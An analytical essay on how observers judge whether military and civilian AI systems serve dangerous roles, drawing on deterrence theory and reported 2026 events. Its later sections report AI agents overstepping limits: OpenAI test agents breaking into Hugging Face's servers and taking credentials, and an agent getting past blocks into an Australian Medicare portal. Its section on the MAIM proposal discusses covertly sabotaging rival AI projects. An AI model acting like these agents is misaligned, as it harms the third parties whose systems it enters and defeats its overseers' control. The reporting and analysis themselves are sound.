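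A press release saying that a system does office work is equally easy to issue whether or not it is true, so honest and dishonest senders will both issue it. Making the signal harder to send doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that being believed is worth 3 units to an honest office, which avoids an inspection, and 60 to a unit secretly planning an attack. Both will send a signal if they have to give up 2 units to do so. If they have to give up 10, only the attackers will send it, and an observer who trusted the signal would believe only them. To separate the two, a signal has to make the honest office lose less than 3 and the attackers more than 60. Letting an inspector read the documents might do this, since an honest office would suffer some embarrassment about its budget and the attackers would lose their secret.

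Cuba once gave such a signal. In 1978 American surveillance flights photographed newly delivered Soviet MiG-23s there, but the pictures could not show the engine parts and weapon fittings that distinguished the conventional export version from one with a nuclear role. A committee that included the defense secretary and the national security adviser met to decide on a response. As Acton recounts, the Cuban armed forces' magazine published high-quality photographs the following February, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA concluded that the aircraft were clearly the export version. Cuba lost little by publishing the pictures because the aircraft were what it said they were. But the uncertainty had lasted months, and in a crisis a government might have only hours.

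### Jervis on telling attack from defence

Sometimes an observer can tell the types apart by their equipment. Jervis examined when this is true of weapons. He started from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, most of the dilemma disappears. Peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning when a neighbour begins to buy weapons for an attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons.

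Jervis combined this with another question, whether attacking is easier than defending, and described four possible worlds. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage but postures still look alike, states can safely react slowly. Jervis thought this was the usual condition in history. If postures look different but attack is easier, states get warning of aggression but may still suffer it. In the safest world, postures look different and defence has the advantage.

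Observers can't always tell by looking at a weapon whether it is for attack or defence. A fort can't be used to invade anyone. Anti-aircraft missiles look just as defensive, because they are used only when the other side's planes come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis remarks that "criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests". He still thought that observers could often judge whether a weapon was more useful for attack or defence, even when they could not classify it as purely one or the other.

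An observer may learn more about an AI model's role from its tools and connections than from the model itself. Jervis notes that states pay special attention to actions a peaceful state would have no reason to take, such as building a railway with no commercial value. Similarly, a live link between a finance office's model and a missile-warning sensor would be suspicious because finance work would not need one.

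However, a rival could correctly identify a role as catastrophic-stakes and still be wrong about the intention behind it. For example, a model that helps a country detect incoming missiles has a catastrophic-stakes role but a defensive purpose.

### Why an owner may prefer ambiguity

The simplest motive for giving one system both roles is to save money, as with shared satellites. In his study of warheads (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), Acton describes the savings from dual-use missiles and aircraft as dramatic.

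An owner may also want to hide its most valuable systems among others that look the same. North Korea has many regional missiles but probably enough nuclear material to arm only a small fraction of them. Unless the United States could identify the nuclear-armed missiles, it would struggle to destroy the country's nuclear force. Acton doesn't know whether North Korea planned this ambiguity or just benefits from it.

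Zhao and Li think a third motive, deterrence, is the one that now makes China reluctant to separate its forces. But to keep American analysts confused in a crisis, China might send its nuclear missiles into the field earlier than it otherwise would. The United States might mistake this for preparation to use them, which would be a form of Acton's misinterpreted warning.

A rival that knows about these motives has reason to discount an owner's claim that its system is routine, since an owner with something to hide would say the same. Russian officials and experts, for example, have doubted American assurances that planned hypersonic gliders will carry only conventional warheads. Silence is also hard to interpret. A state that explained how to recognise its nuclear missiles would help an enemy target them, so even a government with no plan to attack may refuse to do so. Owners whose only motive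 is to save money have less to lose by being open, and the Carnegie Endowment expects them to be more willing to declare what their weapons carry.

Assurances are easier to believe when the owner has its own reasons to keep them. The United States has a policy of not flying live nuclear warheads on combat aircraft outside a crisis or conflict, and Russia reportedly has a similar one. Acton finds these policies highly credible because they prevent accidents and keep the warheads secure, which both governments want anyway. By the same reasoning, a rival might believe that an army keeps its secret data away from a public chatbot, since the army would want that even if no one were watching.

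### Spying, defence and preparation for attack

Signals come close to pooling completely when one state finds another inside its computer networks, because attackers, spies and defenders all break in. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, extended the security dilemma to this case. A precise and damaging cyberattack usually needs long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants even the option of attacking has to break in well beforehand. Buchanan describes an operation in which the US National Security Agency followed a group of Chinese hackers back to five of the computers they worked from. The agency learned whom they planned to target and which tools they used, which helped it protect American networks. If the Chinese operators had discovered the intrusion, they would have had little reason to think it was defensive.

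In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham consider what a victim could learn from the intrusion itself. More traffic between the hidden code and its controller might mean that an attack is near, but ordinary spying can produce the same increase. Intruders in a power station's control system are more likely to be preparing an attack than intruders in an office network, though they are not always doing so. The intruder can do little to make its purpose clear. If it admits to being in the network, the victim will remove it, and a promise only to spy gives little assurance because the same access can be used to wipe files. Some evidence suggests that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage. If it did, a victim who correctly identified its purpose at the start would later have been wrong.

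Because the victim can learn so little from the intrusion, it relies on the other terms in the calculation. Buchanan expects leaders to be swayed by how much they trust the intruder, which affects the prior, by how critical the network is, which affects H, and by how threatening they find intrusions in general. When Russian hackers entered unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy defense secretary told Congress's intelligence committees that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", but Buchanan and Cunningham treat the operation as intelligence collection.

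Sceptics can point to studies using past incidents, surveys and simulations, which have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. Leaders may expect the damage to be small (a low H) or have strong political reasons to avoid a fight (a high C). Buchanan and Cunningham accept that their evidence could support this view, but point out that the United States had not had a military crisis with China since both countries developed these capabilities. Their caution seems justified, because the record comes mostly from calmer conditions. It shows that observers with low priors seldom respond, as the model would predict, but is much less informative about observers who already fear a war.

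### Real observers and the option to wait

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert McNamara and John F. Kennedy drew different conclusions from the same evidence about how Soviet MiG-21 fighters were armed. McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that if there were nuclear warheads for the missiles in Cuba, the United States had to assume there were some for the aircraft too. Kennedy thought the fighters probably carried conventional bombs, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to let a nuclear war start so haphazardly. Kennedy was right about the aircraft, but Bayes' rule could not have settled the argument, because they started with different priors and had almost no evidence that would bring them to agree.

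Acton thinks it was reasonable for military planners to assume the worst, because overlooking a nuclear weapon could do far more harm than imagining one. The threshold formula supports acting on that assumption, but not believing it. A probability of 0.2 can justify treating an aircraft as nuclear even though it probably isn't. If planners forget this difference and record the probability as 1 instead of 0.2, no later sign can lower it under Bayes' rule.

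Research cited by the Carnegie Endowment suggests that people also tend to make the opposite mistake of rounding small probabilities down to zero, after which no sign can raise them. But Acton expects leaders in a crisis to give frightening possibilities too much weight. Real observers may therefore swing further between calm and alarm than the observer in the illustrative example. The observer is also usually an organisation. Buchanan and Cunningham note that an intrusion that specialists see as routine may alarm senior officials, and that the specialists may not be in the room.

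Even trained people with good data estimate probabilities poorly. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. Nobody has comparable data on how often a ministry's AI system is planning a war. When the harms are hard to measure, Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the observer's belief, p, and calculating how much worse a missed attack (H) must be than a false alarm (C) to justify responding. H must be more than (1 − p)/p times C, which is 99 times at p = 0.01 and 4 times at p = 0.2. Ministers could then debate whether missing a real attack would be four times as bad as a false alarm without putting a number on either.

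The model also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 medical model with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and investigates between them.

Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation always reveals the true role and adds a loss of 1 unit, but that the delay lets 20 of the 100 units of harm occur if the role is catastrophic. The average loss from investigating is then 1 + 20p. Investigating is the best choice when p is between 0.0125 and 0.16, so the observer in a crisis, whose p is 0.2, still responds at once. If the delay let only 5 units of harm occur, the upper threshold would rise to 0.4 and the same observer would investigate first.

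Time is therefore very valuable, and AI may leave less of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that some military uses of automation may shorten the time for verification and political judgement, in a setting where others can mistake an error for a deliberate act. Waiting also helps only if the observer can expect to learn something. If both roles use the same amount of electricity, watching a data centre's power supply for another day won't help the observer tell which role is active.

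## Models, networks and data centres shared by armed forces and the public

Two roles can be harder to tell apart from outside when they share models, networks or data centres. The US armed forces are the best-documented case, because a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made contracts, court filings and officials' remarks public in 2026. The records still leave large gaps, especially about where each set of model weights runs.

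### An office chatbot for three million people

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal for commercial chatbots, in December 2025. It is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google's Gemini for Government came first, Vincent reports, and versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Claude was also supposed to be included, but the dispute prevented it.

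Most of the known work is ordinary. OpenAI lists summaries of policy documents, drafts of procurement papers and compliance checklists. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), one official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT was better for text.

It is less clear whether the portal's users have agents or only chatbots. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (Department of War), the Pentagon says they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Yet in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The same official did four hours' worth of government-system work in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The Pentagon and the official may mean different things by "agent". A saved set of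 instructions for filling in travel forms is an agent in a loose sense, but it would not meet the working criteria that Staufer and colleagues used for their index. The difference matters because a chatbot that only returns text needs a person to pass on or act on its output.

Another official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. If that office writes assessments for commanders, every assessment now passes through some AI tool, perhaps one that the Pentagon announced for routine paperwork. Shanahan warned about this indirect route. The portal's limit to unclassified material narrows the route but doesn't close it, because a background paper can start there and end up in a secret briefing.

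It is unclear how much these chatbots differ from the ones the public uses. The Department of War promises "a familiar commercial experience", but neither it nor OpenAI identifies the underlying weights. A New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, offers a small clue. In it, a Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Four days is long enough to change the hosting, filters and instructions, but very short for retraining and testing a model. Unless Google had prepared a government version in advance, the military probably received something close to the public one.

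### Claude on the classified networks

In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* confirmed that Anthropic's models were running on classified networks. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that their uses included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic had also deployed the models at the National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The statement does not describe their work there, and the laboratories also do a great deal of unclassified science.

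Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how the military version of its model differs from the public one. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when given classified material, understand defence documents better, and are stronger in certain languages and in reading cybersecurity data. The New York Times article describes Claude Gov as a version of the public model amended for classified networks. The two therefore share an origin and probably much of their training, but an outsider who tested only public Claude would be misled about what Claude Gov would agree to do.

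Even that much is disputed for OpenAI. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document that includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that the signed contract omits the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer told Biddle that the document was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard that. The records came from a lawsuit seeking only final contracts, and nothing in them is marked as a draft. They also support a less contested finding, reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), that the prototypes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build in July 2025 became the basis of the AI tools on classified networks. Their intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

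A secret network is therefore a poor guide to the role of a model on it. Clerks with security clearances also do routine work, such as summarising budgets. The Pentagon's announcement of the classified agreements covers warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", which means running the organisation. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the new tools.

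The company that built a model may be unable to see what role it plays after a military deploys it. According to *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" partly on the theory that it might interfere with operations. The claim is still plausible, since a classified network that reported its users' requests to a private company would be badly designed.

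The Pentagon's own information was imperfect too. Officials told the New York Times in August that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude for Government had replaced it. In September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Vincent the figure was about 90 per cent. The air force had written to its contractors in July, ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software, but within a month it told them to stand by.

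### Maven, and what Claude did in it

On the public record, Maven is where a commercial language model has come closest to decisions about killing. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in huge quantities of video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. The software company Palantir took over and built the present Maven Smart System. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* divides the system's work into generating targets, matching munitions to them, and assessing the damage afterwards. CENTCOM is the US command responsible for the Middle East.

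American media linked the armed forces' use of Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and then to the war on Iran. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* collects these reports, along with quite different accounts of Claude's role. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought Claude had probably done "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images. A Pentagon logistics programmer told a local news site that the department was integrating a Claude-based system with many core operational decisions.

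Defense One's account is the most detailed, and it is partly inference. Maven's tools for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any large language model, so Claude can't have been essential to them. The article, drawing on the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped other parts of Maven work together and did not itself recommend targets. That would make Claude's role smaller than the headlines suggested, but it would not make it routine. An officer who asks an interface to compare forty possible targets sees the ones it presents, in its wording, and a commander may act on the result.

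On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently never updated its records. No public evidence shows that Claude, or any AI model, introduced the mistake. Defense One argues that Maven let planners move faster than people could check the data, which is reasonable to suspect but hard to prove from outside. The investigation does establish that the building's role changed, that the change was visible on the ground, and that a targeting database kept the old role for a decade.

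Maven no longer uses Claude. Michael said in September that the system had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. In early 2026 the Pentagon's office portal ran Gemini and its targeting system ran Claude, so the model's name gave some hint of its role. By September both systems had ChatGPT and Grok, so the name no longer gave that hint. The Pentagon had a sensible reason for using several models, since Michael thought it had been a mistake to depend on a single supplier.

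Maven itself is being used for a wider range of work. A Pentagon official says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026), and they are unlikely to all be choosing targets. A spy who learns that an officer has logged in to Maven can therefore infer much less about the officer's work than before.

| Deployment | Known or reported use | How firm the evidence is |
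|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Unclassified office work | Confirmed by the Pentagon; weights not identified |
| Claude on classified networks | Intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Claude in Maven | Interface between the system's parts | Presence confirmed by the Pentagon; the task is a press account |
| Claude in the Venezuela and Iran operations | Anything from sorting images to planning | Press reports |
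| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Not stated | Presence confirmed by the Pentagon |
| Mythos at the National Security Agency | Testing US defences, seeking weaknesses in foreign networks | Unnamed officials in the New York Times |

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency could still use it experimentally despite the ban, and uses it for both defence and preparation for attack. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the agency means to repair it or exploit it. A Chinese analyst who learned only that the agency was using Mythos would struggle to tell which purpose it served, like Buchanan's hacked network owner, and would not even have an intrusion to examine.

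Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Desmarais that outsiders find this hard to follow because "everything happens in an interface", whereas ammunition and weapons can be seen. The table above exists largely because two organisations fell out, and there is no equivalent for China or Russia.

### How conventional networks reach nuclear command

None of the deployments in the table is part of the nuclear command system (NC3), as far as the public record shows. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same article, he called indirect integration, through systems next to the nuclear ones, "all but certain".

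US doctrine gives nuclear command five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. The popular picture of a president with a briefcase reflects only the last two. Monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world, and most of that information comes from sensors and analysts who also serve conventional commanders. The air force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and Shanahan describes a "staggering" number of others that feed into them or could, including Maven's image-recognition models. An error by these models could become more credible as it moves up the chain of command if other reports seem to agree with it.

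Pentagon planners have also been deliberately connecting conventional and nuclear command systems. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the department's programme for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang report that its architecture lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where "appropriate", as a primary line of effort. The military case is strong, because conventional aircraft refuel and escort nuclear bombers, and a commander who could not see both would create a different danger. But "appropriate" does not specify how far the integration goes, and a foreign analyst has no way to find out.

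Klare and Liang's main scenario concerns the enemy's nuclear command rather than America's own. At the start of a war between two nuclear-armed countries, one plans limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Its staff would ordinarily check the plan for targets that also matter to the enemy's nuclear forces. In this scenario, AI software helps write the plan, comparing options faster than the staff could and on more criteria. If its programmers coded it badly or trained it on incomplete data, the software may give too little weight to the danger of escalation, and the plan may include a strike on a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) site.

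Suppose the software ranks communications bunkers by how much their loss would slow the enemy's air defences. One bunker ranks first because an unusual number of cables run into it. The cables are there because it also relays orders to missile brigades, but the database describes it as an air-defence headquarters, so the software doesn't lower its score. The planners see a high score and a short justification, approve the strike, and the enemy loses contact with some of its nuclear forces. The crisis could then follow any of the three routes that Acton described.

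Klare and Liang offer the scenario as a possibility, and no such strike has happened. Its first half looks more realistic after Minab, where a database held an out-of-date role for a building and the checks failed to catch it. Human planners also make this mistake without AI, and better software might catch it more often if it had good data on nuclear sites and were told to check. But with AI, a staff that used to vet thirty targets a day may now face several hundred. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but it doesn't set how long they must spend on each. Klare and Liang see a further danger if the weapons are also partly autonomous, because those responsible for the planning software and those responsible for the weapons may each assume that the other has considered escalation.

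### Drones over the Gulf

AI models and the networks around them run in data centres, some of which were attacked in 2026. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. The next day, something hit an Amazon Web Services data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss and, in places, water damage from firefighting. The damage disrupted services for customers including banks and payment firms.

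Iran's reasons are less well documented than the damage. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, described the Bahrain attack as a way to identify the role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means the attacker had not yet established the building's role, though the wording may partly reflect translation.

The evidence of military use is thin. Amazon's cloud business openly supplies the Pentagon and is one of the eight companies in the classified-network agreements, but this does not show that the US armed forces used these particular buildings. Pentagon contracting rules normally require suppliers to keep the department's data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises an exception, so a commercial site in the Gulf probably held little of it. Other armed forces or intelligence services could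 have been customers there. Amazon did not publish a list of tenants, and cloud companies would not be expected to.

In these strikes, a state attacked commercial computing while citing possible military use, but they are weak evidence that Iran misread anything. Its leaders may have believed the buildings were serving American forces, or they may have wanted to hurt the Gulf economies and found the military explanation convenient. Iran was already being bombed and had little more to lose by acting on a false alarm, so even a slight suspicion could have been enough for it to strike.

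### What the law of war says about a shared building

The law of war has no separate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions classes every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these rules as customary law that binds every state.

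If an army rents a twentieth of the machines in a data centre and runs targeting software on them, the building may meet the first test even though the other tenants are hospitals and shops. The second test is harder for an attacker to meet, because cloud companies keep spare capacity so that work can move elsewhere when a site fails. If the targeting software restarts in another country within a minute, the attacker has gained very little. A general suspicion that data centres help the enemy would satisfy neither test. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

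An attacker must do everything feasible to verify what a target is. Even if the target is lawful, the attacker must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count in that comparison. If an attack burns down a server hall and a hospital two hundred kilometres away loses its records, the harm is foreseeable, but the attacker may have had no way of knowing that the hospital was a customer.

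Defending parties must also, to the maximum extent feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives. For cloud computing, this would mean running military work on separate machines, preferably in separate buildings. An army that rents ordinary commercial capacity for targeting because it is cheaper would have trouble showing that separation was not feasible. But the duty falls on states, and "feasible" includes military considerations as well as practical ones. Separation would also remove the concealment that a government's systems have among thousands of others.

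All these rules work only if someone can find out what the object is being used for. An observer can count the tanks that cross a bridge. But a cloud provider can move a customer's work from one data hall to another overnight, so an attacker who correctly identified a hall as a military objective may hit a payroll system if they bomb it the next day.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Data centres in the Gulf became targets in a war that had started for other reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes an arrangement that would make some data centres targets in peacetime because of the AI inside them. The three fear that a state that built AI far beyond human ability might use it to dominate every other state, or might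 lose control of it. Its rivals would have reason to prevent either, and could steal secrets, corrupt a training run through a covert cyberattack, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, the three expect none to race for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position.

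Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise how much depends on telling a dangerous project from ordinary computing. They want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, build large data centres far from cities, make the steps of escalation clear beforehand, and consider inspections, some carried out with AI. They worry most about a loop in which AI systems do AI research with little human involvement, each generation producing a better one.

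Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made the most direct criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can use spies and satellites to count chips and measure power, but they learn little that way about a breakthrough in algorithms, which could let a modest cluster overtake a large one. Arnold feared that states would overlook an important project or sabotage an unimportant one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the timing. If the line is the start of self-improving research, rivals may notice too late to act, so he wanted an earlier line that outsiders could see more easily. At RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that sabotage could reliably stop work spread over many sites, and thought attacks on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war they were meant to prevent.

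Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a leading AI project is hard to hide because it needs enormous data centres and a large staff, and because intelligence agencies are good at recruiting employees and breaking into company networks. They add that deterrence has never required perfect information and that the critics' alternatives have serious problems of their own.

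The reply is strongest for training, which is large and slow and involves many people who talk about their work. It is less convincing for the research loop, which mostly involves running many copies of finished models to write code and test ideas. AI companies sell the same service to customers. A cluster might run coding agents for banks during the day and for the company's own researchers at night, and only a well-placed spy could tell the two uses apart.

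A dangerous project can also be small. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers would take a few minutes and a few hundred dollars. Some widely used encryption depends on this factoring being hard. Most of the algorithms would be useless, but one success is enough when answers are easy to check. Observers could not detect a job this small by looking at a data centre's cooling towers.

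Dangerous projects are even harder to identify when they are rare. Suppose one of a hundred large clusters houses a dangerous project, and a certain sign appears in 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, and they assume a more reliable sign than spies are likely to have. On average, the sign will flag about eleven clusters, each with a 1 in 12 chance of being the dangerous one. That chance would justify more spying and, for a sufficiently frightened government, might justify a cyberattack, but it is far too low to justify an air strike on a nuclear-armed country.

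Covert sabotage may also pass for an accident. The Los Alamos researchers worry that AI could make it impossible to attribute an attack with confidence, and an aggressor who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to hold back. Under MAIM, engineers whose training run keeps failing might not realise that a rival is warning them, so the warning would deter nobody. Or they might blame a rival for their own bug, and their government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

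## AI tests and errands that looked like attacks

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported an intrusion to law enforcement without knowing that it came from another company's AI test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent that had broken into part of the company's production systems, and says that nobody yet knew which model powered it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and the models broke in while looking for the answers.

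### What Hugging Face could see

From more than 17,000 logged events, Hugging Face could work out what the intruder had done, in what order, and which passwords and keys it had touched. It correctly inferred from the speed and number of the actions that the intruder was an AI agent. It also correctly identified the software around the model as a tool for security research.

Hugging Face was less successful at identifying the model's origin. It considered either a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In both cases, someone outside the AI companies would have been using a model to attack. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own models with their usual refusals reduced. It said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. To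 its credit, it accused nobody and acknowledged what it did not know.

The break-in was real, but Hugging Face misread its purpose. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

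The incident also included a purer false alarm. The agents scattered code from hacking exercises across Hugging Face's systems, and the defenders could not reliably tell it from rootkits, which are hidden programs that give an intruder lasting control. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. That was sensible, since rebuilding a server does far less harm than leaving a real rootkit in place. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the logs were full of the agents' monologues. Such text might mention a test, but a real attacker could plant the same words.

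The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists signs that an attack is the work of an AI agent rather than a human hacker, including many actions in parallel, repeated actions and invented log entries. These signs are about as likely in a test that has gone astray as in a hostile operation, so they provide almost no evidence about the agent's purpose.

OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually settled the question by comparing what each had found. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own test runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already identified two of those credentials as stolen and replaced them, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.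 Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records later corrections to the public account of the campaign's length, the datasets involved and the part played by third parties.

OpenAI had received a warning more than three weeks earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning its research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Unlike Hugging Face, which had misjudged the activity because it did not know about the test, OpenAI's staff knew about the test and took too much comfort from it. When a server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day.

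### Models that refused to help the defender

Hugging Face first tried using leading commercial AI models to help read the logs, which meant sending their providers large quantities of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company's systems.

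Here the observer that raised the false alarm was an automatic filter. A defender studying an attack and a criminal preparing one may submit exactly the same commands, so the text alone is little help in telling them apart. A provider that helps a criminal may face a scandal, but when it turns away a defender, the defender bears most of the harm. The provider therefore counts only a small part of C in the threshold formula and will refuse at a lower level of suspicion than would be best for everyone.

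The intruding models had no such obstacle, because OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. Willison (2026) considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. It did not object to safeguards on commercial models.

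OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. The programme relies on who the user is instead of what the request contains, and Hickey thought the user was the best guide to a system's role. It only helps defenders who enrol before they need it. A hospital or a small power company would probably have met the same problem, but a US military command might not have, since Anthropic describes its government models as refusing less often.

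### An errand in an Australian health portal

The agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request, not taking a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States, the date most accounts give), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

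Nothing on the public record suggests that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, noticed the activity at the time. Its first action in the published timeline was on the afternoon of 11 September, when staff made their daily check of an inbox for security tips from the public. An email from OpenAI had been there for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that it delayed telling the agency because it wanted to give a full account. As far as anyone has shown, the agency had formed no view of the activity before then, so it had not mistaken the agent for a spy, a criminal or a member of the public.

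When staff did read the email, they treated it as a report of a website weakness. On 14 September the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and the team confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, adds that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the slow start. The email presented the matter as a security vulnerability, although it also said an OpenAI model had used the flaw to run instructions on the server and read internal files.

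It is still unclear how much of a break-in this was. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the agent had met blocks and "found a way around" them, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that the site's own code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no password. The files the agent allegedly wrote to the server might have been charts that the portal created whenever someone asked for one. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it was a hack in the normal sense.

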